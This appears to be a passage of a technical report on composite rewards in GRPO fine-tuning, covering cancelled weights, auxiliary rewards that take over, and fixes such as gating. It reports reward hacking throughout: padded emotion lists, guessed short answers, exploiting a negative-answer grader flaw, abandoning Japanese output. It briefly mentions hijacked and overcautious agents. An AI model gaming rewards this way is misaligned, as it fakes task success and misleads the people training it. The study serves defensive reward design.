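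Giving rare values more weight has nearly the same effect on the average score. A weight of nine exactly offsets p = 0.1, and it lowers the confidence at which entering a value raises the expected reward from 54% to about 12%. It is better to base the weight on how harmful a missed value is relative to an invented one. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex records, separates these two errors because they carry different risks.

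Under GRPO, however, such a weight may have no effect. When the answers in a group differ only in the allergy field, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of nine. The weight matters only if other fields also vary, in which case it makes the allergy field count for more relative to them. When each document has a single label, weighting the rare class in the grader has no effect. Neither does subtracting the score expected from guessing, if the correction is the same for every answer to a prompt. *PhysFieldBench* (2026) uses a chance-normalized reward of this general kind but also balances the answer options, which changes the expected reward from guessing.

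*DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) also adjusts rewards to counter imbalance in GRPO. Customers with their own training loop can make a class weight take effect by applying it after the division or by leaving the division out, as Yu and colleagues did. On a hosted service whose update rule is unknown, repeating rare examples is more dependable than weighting them.

F1 over the non-empty fields removes the credit for correct nulls, but about 66% of the letters have no optional value at all. If the model also leaves those fields empty, F1 is zero divided by zero, so the grader needs a rule for this case. If two empty sets score 1, as in the table, the guesser still averages 0.66. If letters with no optional value always score 0, the model loses no reward by inventing values in them. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, avoids the undefined case by counting every single-valued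 field, filled or not, in both precision and recall. Both then equal the share of correct fields, so the guesser scores 0.88 again.

Rewarding recall without precision leaves a wider loophole. *MedRepBench* (2025) used average recall as the reward for extracting laboratory results and reports a 6% gain in recall after training on 800 reports. That reward does not penalize invented results. *HUOZIIME* (2026), which extracts facts about a user for a phone keyboard, penalizes an empty answer when the text has content, but it also adds 0.2 for every field in a valid record, whether or not the field is correct.

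In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that named the emotions in a video found this kind of loophole. It began to produce long lists, because extra words raised the chance of a match and synonyms were not penalized. *AffectGPT-RL* addressed this by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks when the list is longer than the reference. With three emotions in the reference and six in the answer, the factor is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.61 in the three versions tried. Under the two milder versions, padding could still raise the reward if it more than doubles the match score.

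Giving credit only when all ten fields of a record are right matches how many businesses use the output. *LLMStructBench* (2026) notes that detailed scores can be high even if every document contains a few errors, while many systems accept only fully valid records. But the break-even rule doesn't change, because a record's chance of being entirely right is the product of the chances for its fields. Null is still the better choice wherever it is better for the field alone. The guesser still gets the ordinary letters, 26% of the total, fully right. The reward also becomes sparse, since one illegible field prevents any answer to that letter from scoring.

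Numeric fields have a similar problem if the grader gives credit for closeness. *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2026) explains that a model can keep its average error low by predicting near the common range, while predicting rare values poorly. Its method scores predictions together with those for other examples in the batch, so a model that always gives the same number earns little. A hosted Python grader can't do this because it receives only one answer at a time.

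Lowering f helps under every rule in the table. Zabolotnii lowered it with code that drops an entry unless the text supports it. For example, the code keeps an entry for active cancer only if the text contains both a cancer term and a sign of current disease, such as chemotherapy. This cut false entries on four frequently invented items from 46 to 14. A grader could apply a similar check by crediting an optional value only if the model also quotes the passage it came from. A Python grader can confirm that the passage is in the letter if the customer stores the letter's text with the reference. The model could still quote a real sentence that doesn't support the value, so the exact match with the reference has to stay in the reward.

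## Why training moves to the easiest term of a weighted sum

A composite reward combines graders much as per-field credit combines the fields of a record. OpenAI's name-and-email example uses the formula (name + email) / 2, so the fuzzy match on the name can earn up to 0.5 even when the exact check on the address fails. The formula never scores an answer with the wrong address above one with the right address. Training can still mostly affect the spelling of names, because the model learns only from differences among the answers it samples.

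Suppose the name is "John Doe" and none of four sampled answers has the right address. Two spell the name correctly and two write "Jon Doe", which RapidFuzz's `ratio` scores at 0.93. The totals are 0.50, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.47, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The address carries half the weight but doesn't affect this update, because all four answers score zero on it. If one of the two "Jon Doe" answers had the right address, it would get +1.73, the correctly spelled answers −0.52 each and the remaining one −0.68. The address would then affect the update far more than the spelling, but only because one of the sampled answers already had it right.

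### What a weight multiplies

Write the composite reward as R = Σ wₖRₖ, where Rₖ is the score on term k and wₖ its weight. Training raises the average reward J of the policy π. A standard identity gives the gradient, the direction in which the parameters have to move:

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

Here E is the average over the model's own answers y, and ∇log π(y) is the change in the parameters that makes answer y likelier. The average of ∇log π(y) is zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and making one answer likelier makes others less likely. The average product of a score with a quantity that averages zero is a covariance, so

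∇J = Σ wₖ Cov(Rₖ, ∇log π)

Each weight multiplies a covariance. If all sampled answers to a prompt get the same score on a term, its covariance is zero, and increasing its weight has no effect. This is true whether the model always fails the term or always satisfies it.

The covariance is easier to read for a single behaviour. Suppose the model shows some behaviour in a share p of its answers, and one parameter sets the log-odds of that behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)). The push on this parameter is

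p(1 − p) Σ wₖΔₖ

where Δₖ is how much higher answers with the behaviour score on term k than answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the behaviour occurs in half the answers and close to zero when it is very rare or nearly universal.

In the name-and-email example, suppose the model spells the name correctly half the time and finds the right address 1% of the time. A correct spelling gains 0.07 on the name score, so its push is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.07, or about 0.009. The right address gains a full point on its own score, but its push is 0.0099 × 0.5, or about 0.005. The model therefore learns the missing letter faster, even though the address is worth about 15 times as much.

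Learning the easiest term first does no harm by itself. Once every answer spells the name correctly, the name score stops varying and only the address is left to learn. If two skills don't interfere with each other, the model learns the easier one first and then the harder one, provided the run is long enough. The harm comes when the behaviour that earns the easy score makes success on the hard one rarer, for instance when a reward for short answers teaches the model to skip its working.

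### How standardization cancels a weight

When only one reward term varies within a group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that term's weight, as it did with the ninefold weight on the allergy field. This happens because, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its standardized values.

Take a group of eight answers, none of them correct and three of them well formatted. If format has weight w, three answers score w and five score 0. The mean is 3w/8 and the standard deviation is w√15/8, so w cancels and the formatted answers get

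(5w/8) / (w√15/8) = 1.29

while the others get −0.77. These advantages are the same whether format has a weight of 0.5 or 0.01.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that when a group has only two answers, standardization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. With two yes/no rewards, an answer that earns both therefore beats an answer that earns neither by the same margin as an answer that earns only one would do. *GDPO* (2026) illustrates this loss of information by listing the possible pairs.

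The weights take effect again when a group of eight contains a correct answer. Suppose three answers are formatted, one of the other five is correct, and the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, the three formatted ones get −0.17 each, and the remaining four get −0.52 each. With equal weights, the correct answer and the formatted ones would all get +1.

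How well a small weight protects the main task therefore depends on how often the model answers correctly. If it succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. The table below gives the total advantage of formatted answers and of correct answers in an average group at this success rate. It assumes that every group has three formatted wrong answers and at most one correct answer, which is unformatted.

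| Update | Format weight | Total for formatted answers | Total for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.1 | +2.39 | +0.88 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | +2.21 | +0.89 |
| Without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.1 | +0.07 | +0.25 |
| Without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.01 | −0.11 | +0.29 |

Under GRPO, formatting gets more than twice as much reinforcement as correctness, and cutting its weight tenfold lowers that reinforcement by only 8%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, correctness gets more reinforcement than formatting at either weight, and formatted wrong answers become less likely overall at the smaller weight.

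Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the relative weights within a group. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that it rescales all of a group's advantages by the same factor. The distortion arises because that factor differs between groups. With a format weight of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.048 in the group without a correct answer and 0.287 in the group with one, so the division enlarges format differences about six times as much in the first group, where only format varies.

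Some researchers want this effect. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity score to an accuracy score partly because accuracy alone produces no update when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong. With the diversity score, such groups still produce an update. This helps if diversity is worth having whether or not the answers are right. Better formatting is probably of little use to a customer who wants correct invoices if the invoices are still wrong.

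The claim that weights cancel on OpenAI's service is still an inference, but the name-and-email problem depends less on the update rule. If all the email addresses sampled for a prompt are wrong, any method that compares those answers can only reinforce differences in the names.

### A model in which the easy reward always wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, asked whether adding a second, perfectly legitimate reward can by itself make a model worse at its main task. They analysed a small mathematical model with two yes/no rewards. The primary reward measures the real task, such as correctness, and the auxiliary reward measures a side property, such as brevity. For a given prompt, the policy chooses among three strategies, which earn rewards with these probabilities:

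| Strategy | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Favour the auxiliary reward | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Favour the primary reward | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The number η measures how compatible the two rewards are. At η = 0, no answer can earn both. The chance that an honest attempt at the task succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards is ρ. The model thus has one asymmetry, since an honest attempt may fail at the task but a short guess is always short.

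A rule for combining two rewards is symmetric if swapping them doesn't change the result, as with a plain average. Li and colleagues' main theorem covers every symmetric rule that gives a higher score for earning one reward than for earning neither, and at least as high a score for earning both as for earning one. Under such a rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the auxiliary strategy towards 1 from any starting policy, even one that gives the primary strategy a much higher probability.

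The reason shows up in the average rewards. With f as the combining rule, the auxiliary strategy's lead over the primary strategy is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

Under a plain average with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the auxiliary strategy earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, while the primary strategy earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Both get the same credit for joint success and for earning a single reward, but the primary strategy earns nothing in 9% of attempts.

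GRPO standardizes rewards within random groups, so a higher average reward doesn't by itself prove a higher expected advantage. Li and colleagues show that an answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the other rewards in the group stay fixed. The auxiliary strategy's rewards are at least as good, so its expected advantage is higher under any current policy.

The primary strategy can still become more common for a while. A strategy's expected update is its expected advantage multiplied by its current probability, so the probability of a common strategy can rise faster than that of a rare one with a higher advantage. Li and colleagues computed how training would change a policy that initially favoured the primary reward 45% of the time, the auxiliary reward 5% of the time and neither 50% of the time. The primary strategy became more common at first, as the share favouring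 neither reward fell. The auxiliary strategy then overtook it and reached 99% after 10,235 updates.

Whether this outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the user values. Suppose correctness is worth 0.9 to the user and brevity 0.1. In the path just described, the true reward rises at first and then falls towards 0.19, although the primary strategy alone would earn 0.83. In general, with true weights w_P and w_A, the auxiliary strategy is worse whenever ρw_P > w_A. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that holds when honest attempts succeed more than one time in nine. For a user who valued both rewards equally, the auxiliary strategy would be the right choice, because it earns more in total. A plain average therefore treats a short wrong answer as being as good as a long correct one, and few customers who write (correct + short) / 2 would accept that trade.

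### What the theorem leaves out

The success rate ρ is fixed in this model. The policy can attempt the task more or less often, but it can't get better at it, which is the usual purpose of training. The auxiliary strategy's lead is smaller at higher values of ρ and disappears at ρ = 1, where whichever strategy was more common at the start wins. In a real run, the outcome would depend on whether the policy improves at the task before it stops attempting it.

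The theorem's result also depends on which strategies it allows. Both active strategies have the same chance η of earning both rewards, so the policy can't choose to solve the problem and then format the result properly. With many format rewards, a policy could do both. That strategy would average 0.5 + 0.5ρ under equal weights, which beats the auxiliary strategy's 0.5 + 0.5η whenever ρ exceeds η. The theorem therefore fits rewards that compete with working on the task, such as brevity or speed, better than it fits a reward for valid JSON. It also fits the name-and-email grader poorly, because reading the document carefully helps with both fields.

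The theorem describes where training ends up but gives little information about how long that takes. In one case Li and colleagues computed, the takeover needed about a million updates, far more than a typical fine-tuning job. The analysis also follows the average update on a single prompt, with no KL penalty and no effect of one prompt on another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only two yes/no rewards. But they observed similar takeovers when they trained language models on mathematics and programming, so the mechanism isn't just a product of these simplifications.

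### How small an auxiliary weight has to be

Most designers would give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight, which makes the rule asymmetric, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Li and colleagues examined this case numerically for groups of eight and rewards that no answer can earn together (η = 0). The table gives the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which the policy still settles on the primary strategy.

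| Success rate ρ | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, 85% primary strategy at the start | GRPO, 10% primary strategy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the limit is ρ, the point at which both strategies earn the same on average. Standardization makes small auxiliary weights safer on easy prompts and less safe on hard ones. At a success rate of 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe. Most groups then consist largely of primary successes, and a lone answer that earns only the auxiliary reward gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the gap between the two weights.

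When 30% of primary attempts succeed, the outcome depends on the starting policy. If the policy begins with 10% primary attempts, only 3% of its answers succeed, and about 78% of groups of eight contain no success. In those groups the auxiliary weight cancels, which is why Li and colleagues found no safe ratio down to 0.001. If the policy begins with 85% primary attempts, only about 9% of groups lack a success, and ratios up to 0.21 are safe.

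A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so a weight that works on the easy ones may fail on the hard ones. The customer can't solve this by tuning the weight, because the safe value depends on the model's success rate, which differs between prompts and changes during training. Removing prompts that the model almost never gets right should help more, since they supply most of the groups in which only the auxiliary reward varies.

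### When one term varies more than the others

A term can also dominate because its scores are more spread out, even if it is no easier to satisfy. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely the advantage follows each reward in a large group:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i after weighting, Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the expression reduces to σᵢ/σ. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the update depends almost entirely on the second. Hu and colleagues give a three-reward example in which one reward supplies 91% of the group's variance.

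Two graders that both run from 0 to 1 can differ widely in spread. BLEU scores for competent answers may differ by a few hundredths, while an exact check returns either 0 or 1. With equal weights, the exact check then dominates whenever it varies at all. For yes/no scores, spread depends on the success rate. A format score has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the answers pass, while a correctness score has one of 0.22 when 5% pass. The format score's spread shrinks towards zero as the model masters the format, so its dominance can fade during training.

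Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Two is better than one*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without reference answers, using two signals from the model itself. The first was an agreement score, which measured how many of the other sampled solutions reached the same final answer, combined with a small format reward. The second was a certainty score, which measured how confident the model was in each word it wrote. Each signal had a weight of 0.5.

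Joarder and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in when the scores were standardized. One run added the raw scores before standardizing, as ordinary GRPO does, and the other standardized each score separately before adding them. At each step, they calculated how strongly each score pushed on the probabilities of the generated tokens. With raw scores, the push from certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the push from agreement throughout training. With separate standardization, the two were of similar size.

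The imbalance also affected accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the run with raw scores peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280. The other run peaked at 73.0% and was still at 67.2% at that step. A model trained on certainty alone degenerates into short, confident templates that never reach an answer, so a run dominated by certainty should also decline. The runs differed only in the order of two calculations, so this is good evidence that spread alone can override the chosen weights.

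Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment is more dramatic but harder to interpret. They trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, using BLEURT and a Japanese readability score as rewards. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output, an English paraphrase of the source, scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

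Ichihara and colleagues blame the larger variance of the readability score. But that score is also broken and very easy to maximize, since it gives 0.99 to English text in a Japanese translation task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variance. The other two models' output also became more readable and scored somewhat lower on BLEURT, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred it to the output of the untrained versions 66% and 53% of the time.

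Variance can also come from noise. In a simpler test, Ichihara and colleagues had a program choose among 50 options and gave it three rewards. The rewards reflected nearly the same underlying value but had very different amounts of noise. GRPO learned slowly, or not at all, from the precise rewards. Random noise has zero covariance with any behaviour on average, so it doesn't steer the model toward any option. But it enlarges the standard deviation by which GRPO divides, which weakens the useful part of the signal. A score-model grader that rates the same answer differently each time would have this effect in a multigrader.

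### When two terms conflict

If the term Xᵢ in the formula is below −σᵢ², the reward's correlation with the advantage is negative, and training tends to lower that reward even though its weight is positive. Suppose brevity has a standard deviation of 0.4, completeness has one of 0.1, and their correlation within a group is −0.5. The numerator for completeness is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, and the correlation between completeness and the advantage is about −0.28. Answers with above-average advantages therefore tend to be less complete, despite the positive weight on completeness.

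Easier and more variable terms can in principle coexist with the main task, but conflicting terms force a trade-off. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that has to carry out requests while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. An overcautious agent refuses legitimate requests, and a permissive one is easier to hijack. Standardizing each reward separately removes differences in scale but not this conflict. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that such methods still weight the rewards implicitly, and that the updates for conflicting preferences interfere with one another.

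Pay schemes can create a similar problem. In a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding the easily measured task more strongly can draw effort away from the others, and that weaker incentives, or even a fixed wage, may then be better. The comparison fits best when reward terms conflict, because the tasks in their analysis compete for the worker's effort. It fits GRPO's standardization of rewards less well, because halving an auxiliary weight has no effect in groups where no other term varies, whereas halving a bonus weakens the worker's incentive.

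A customer can check for these problems before training by sampling groups of answers from the starting model and scoring them with each grader separately. If many groups contain no primary success, the auxiliary weight will probably cancel often during training. The standard deviation of each weighted score within groups indicates which term will dominate. The correlation between scores also has to be measured within groups. Across a whole dataset, short answers may look better because easy questions get short, correct answers, even if the shorter answers to any one question are more often wrong.

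## Which ways of combining rewards prevent the takeover

Designers have tried several ways to stop a model from maximizing the easy part of a composite reward at the expense of the real task. They reduce the auxiliary reward's weight, standardize each reward separately, use only the lower score, adjust the weight during training, or give the auxiliary reward only to correct answers. Li and colleagues, who proved the theorem about symmetric rules, tested all five methods on the same problems. Only the last, called gating, avoided a collapse in every test.

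### A comparison on mathematics problems

Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer. One auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens, which a customer might reasonably want. The other was for any final answer below zero, a deliberate grader flaw, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers.

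The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Rule | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Plain average | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
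| Each reward standardized separately | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Adjustable weight (Lagrangian) | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

The scores before training are probably low because of the token limit. The untrained models' responses averaged nearly 500 tokens, so many must have been cut off before reaching an answer. These low starting scores make the plain average look better than it was. The 4B model's score rose from 0.076 to 0.220, but its responses were just nine tokens long, a guessed number in an answer template. The 1.7B model trained this way just answers 1 when asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, which is 4.

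The takeover can also happen late in training. With the negative-answer reward and a plain average, a 30-billion-parameter model kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, so a check halfway through would have shown nothing wrong. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training.

Li and colleagues did most of their runs without a KL penalty, but they also tried two penalty strengths with the plain average, and neither helped. With a coefficient of 0.01 the models still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1 they hardly learned anything. A value in between, such as DeepSeekMath's 0.04, may work, but they didn't test one.

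### Smaller weights

Reducing the weight of the auxiliary reward is the obvious remedy, but it may not work in GRPO because the weight cancels in any group where only the auxiliary reward varies.

*GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, tested smaller weights for a length reward when training DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model. The model received one reward for answering a competition problem correctly and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 85.6% of its responses to AIME, a set of competition problems, were over the limit. GRPO with equal weights cut this to 2.1%. Halving the length weight gave 2.3%, and the share changed visibly only at a quarter of the original weight, when it rose to 4.9%.

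Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.2% to 52.1% and then 53.3% as the weight fell, but it stayed below the untrained model's 55.4%. The test has only 30 problems, so I think differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

A likely reason for the small effect is that the length reward is easy to earn. In a run with the 1.5B version of the model, the length score was nearly perfect after about 100 of the 500 steps. A smaller weight may slow this down, but the model would still have plenty of time to reach a similar score before the run ends.

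Li and colleagues got a similar result with the negative-answer reward. They tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model, and every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2 to 3% accuracy, compared with 31% when the model was trained on the correctness reward alone. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse. A short job with a small weight might finish before it happens, but a customer can't know in advance how long the delay will be.

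The exception is the 4B model with a reward for negative answers, where weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave a pass@4 of 0.616, almost as good as correctness alone. The weights probably worked here only because this was the mildest of the four tests. Another weak remedy, which ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups, also worked in this test and failed in the other three. When trained on correctness alone, the 4B model gave short responses 19.9% of the time but negative answers only 3.9% of the time, so a brevity reward had far more samples to reinforce than a reward for negative answers. The 4B model also learned to solve more problems than the 1.7B model, so fewer of its groups had no correct answer.

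### Standardizing each reward separately

*GDPO* and MO-GRPO (Ichihara and colleagues' method) standardize each reward separately before adding them together. The more successful of Joarder and colleagues' two runs did the same.

*GDPO* gives an example with two answers and two yes/no rewards, in which one answer earns nothing. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of +0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while standardizing each reward separately gives it +0.71 for one and +1.41 for both. (The first value is +0.71 rather than +1 because *GDPO* divides by the sample standard deviation.) The *GDPO* method then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

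When the weights are equal, the *GDPO* method has no advantage in groups where every answer earns exactly one reward, although *GDPO* also claims a benefit there. Take two correct long answers and one wrong short one. Correctness contributes +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, and brevity contributes −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15. The sums are all zero, just as under GRPO. Li and colleagues prove that the rewards always cancel in such groups. Unequal weights would break the tie, because the method applies them after standardizing. For the same reason, a reward with a small weight still has only a small effect in a group without a correct answer.

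Standardizing each reward separately should make weights more effective, but *GDPO*'s length experiment shows little sign of this. Halving the length weight in that setup raised the share of over-long AIME responses only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Cancellation therefore can't be the only reason small weights fail.

#### Where it helped

*GDPO* reports that its method outperforms GRPO on most measures. On tool calls, with ToolRL's reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy over five runs rose from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and none of the outputs had the right format. ToolRL's correctness score has a much wider range than its format score, so the format reward probably had too little effect without the division, which amplifies it in groups where only format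 varies. The same amplification is harmful when the auxiliary reward competes with the task.

On mathematics, separate standardization limited the damage from the length reward without removing it:

| AIME accuracy | Before training | GRPO | Standardized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

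All six trained models did worse on AIME than before training, though their responses were much shorter. With either method, the 1.5B model first maximized the length reward while its correctness score fell. The correctness score then recovered more when the rewards were standardized separately.

MO-GRPO also helped in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, where Llama-3.2-3B had stopped writing Japanese under GRPO. With MO-GRPO, the model's BLEURT score rose slightly, from 0.65 to 0.66, and its readability score from 0.67 to 0.69. GPT-4o-mini preferred the MO-GRPO model's output to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the GRPO-trained model.

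The Chinese experiment suggests that much of this gain came from working around a flawed readability score. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's translations into Chinese were in another language, against 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's preference for its output rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO reached 74.0% with the same penalty, so standardizing each reward separately added 2.5 points once the readability score was fixed.

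MO-GRPO also achieved little when the rewards conflicted. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching the reference's length. Qwen's reward-model score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers regard staying close to the original model as the right outcome, but such a small change may not justify the cost of training.

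#### Why it failed on the other problems

Separate standardization did no better than the plain average in the tests by Li and colleagues. It can even favour a wrong short answer over a correct long one. Suppose a group of eight contains six correct long answers, one wrong long answer and one wrong short answer, and both rewards have the same weight. Using the formula from the start of the report, the advantages are:

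| Answer | GRPO on the sum | Standardized separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long (six) | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| Wrong and long (one) | −2.65 | −2.11 |
| Wrong and short (one) | +0.38 | +0.91 |

Only one answer in the group is short, so standardization gives it a very high score for brevity. Correct answers are common, so each gets a much lower score for correctness. The short guess ends up with more than four times the advantage of a correct answer.

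The effect weakens if correct answers are also often short, because brevity is then no longer rare. In Li and colleagues' three-strategy model, with groups of eight and a 90% success rate, MO-GRPO protects a policy that already favours the task once the chance of earning both rewards exceeds 18%. With an 80% success rate, that chance must exceed 49%.

The findings therefore don't really conflict. MO-GRPO corrects for unequal spread between rewards. That was a problem in translation, where the scores are graded and a plain, faithful translation can do well on both. Li and colleagues used two yes/no rewards on the same scale, but one mattered far more than the other. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal coefficients can be a problem when priorities differ.

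The mathematics experiments are harder to reconcile because both involve a correct answer and a length limit, but their conditions were very different. *GDPO* allowed 4,000 tokens. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B already solved 93.6% of the problems in MATH, an easier benchmark, and 74% of its responses were within the limit. The models of Li and colleagues started with about 5 to 7% correct answers and had to stay under 200 tokens. Plain GRPO didn't collapse in *GDPO*'s experiments either, so the easier task probably matters more than the method.

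With MO-GRPO, each extra uncorrelated reward also dilutes the correctness reward unless the customer gives correctness more weight. Each of K uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.5 for four.

A hosted grader can't standardize within a group, because it scores one answer at a time. Ichihara and colleagues tested a version that might work in a hosted grader, in which they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older dataset, and kept those values fixed. The model didn't exploit the readability score, but they warn that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make learning unstable. A customer could presumably do something similar by dividing each score in a multigrader formula by its typical spread within a group. This would put the graders on a comparable scale but wouldn't give the main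 task priority.

### Minimum rules and adjustable weights

The minimum of two yes/no rewards is 1 only if an answer earns both. A short wrong answer therefore scores 0, but so does a long correct one. If a model can't yet solve a problem in under 200 tokens, the only answers that score are lucky short guesses, and training reinforces those. In the brevity tests of Li and colleagues, both models ended up with the nine-token template.

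With the negative-answer reward, the minimum can give a reward only on the 5% of problems whose correct answers are negative. The 1.7B model got stuck at a pass@4 of 0.387, presumably because it could learn from so few problems. The 4B model began giving negative answers to other problems too. Overall, 76% of its answers were negative, and its pass@4 fell to 0.051.

The minimum did better with Llama models and a brevity limit of 128 tokens. The models learned to reason within the limit and got 55 to 62% of the problems right, compared with 77% when rewarded for correctness alone. A minimum seems reasonable if the model already meets both demands in the same answer fairly often, and if an answer that meets only one is useless. For example, a correct record is useless if the customer's software can't read it.

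The Lagrangian rule changes the auxiliary weight during training. Li and colleagues required at least half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. The weight started at 0.5 and moved after every batch by

0.05 × (0.5 − share of responses that earned the auxiliary reward)

without going below zero. Once nearly every response was short, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the rest of the run rewarded only correctness. The Qwen models still didn't recover. By then their groups probably contained hardly any worked solutions, so the correctness reward could only reinforce lucky guesses.

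This constraint guarantees a minimum level of brevity, but a customer would more likely want a minimum level of correctness. Li and colleagues didn't test that kind of constraint, so their result doesn't rule out constraints in general. Customers of a hosted service may not be able to use constraints anyway, because they fix the formula when they create the job.

They also adapted PG-OT, a method from image generation that favours answers on the Pareto front. An answer is on the front if no other answer in the group is at least as good on one reward and better on the other. The method therefore favours a short wrong answer unless the group contains a short correct one. Training with this method collapsed in all four tests.

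### Paying the auxiliary reward only for correct answers

A gate makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. *GDPO* gated its length reward so that it equaled 1 only if the response was both correct and within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the effect on DeepSeek-R1-7B under GRPO, with AIME accuracy first and the share of over-long responses second.

| Length weight | Without a gate | With a gate |
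|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 56.5%, 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% |

Accuracy was higher with the gate at every weight, but many more responses were over the length limit. Each reduction in the weight gave longer responses and slightly higher accuracy, so the weight also became a usable control. Combining the gate with separate standardization worked better still. At a weight of 1, accuracy was 57.7% and only 12.3% of responses were over-long, making the model more accurate and far more concise than before training. The combination works well because a wrong answer gets the lowest score on both rewards, so it can't have a positive advantage.

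Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating. With a primary score P, an auxiliary score A and a weight λ, the reward is

P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct one scores 1. They prove that, in their three-strategy model, GRPO with this reward settles on the primary strategy from any starting policy and for any positive λ, provided that honest attempts sometimes succeed and that the two rewards don't always occur together. The main step in the proof is that an answer earning only the auxiliary reward has the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive.

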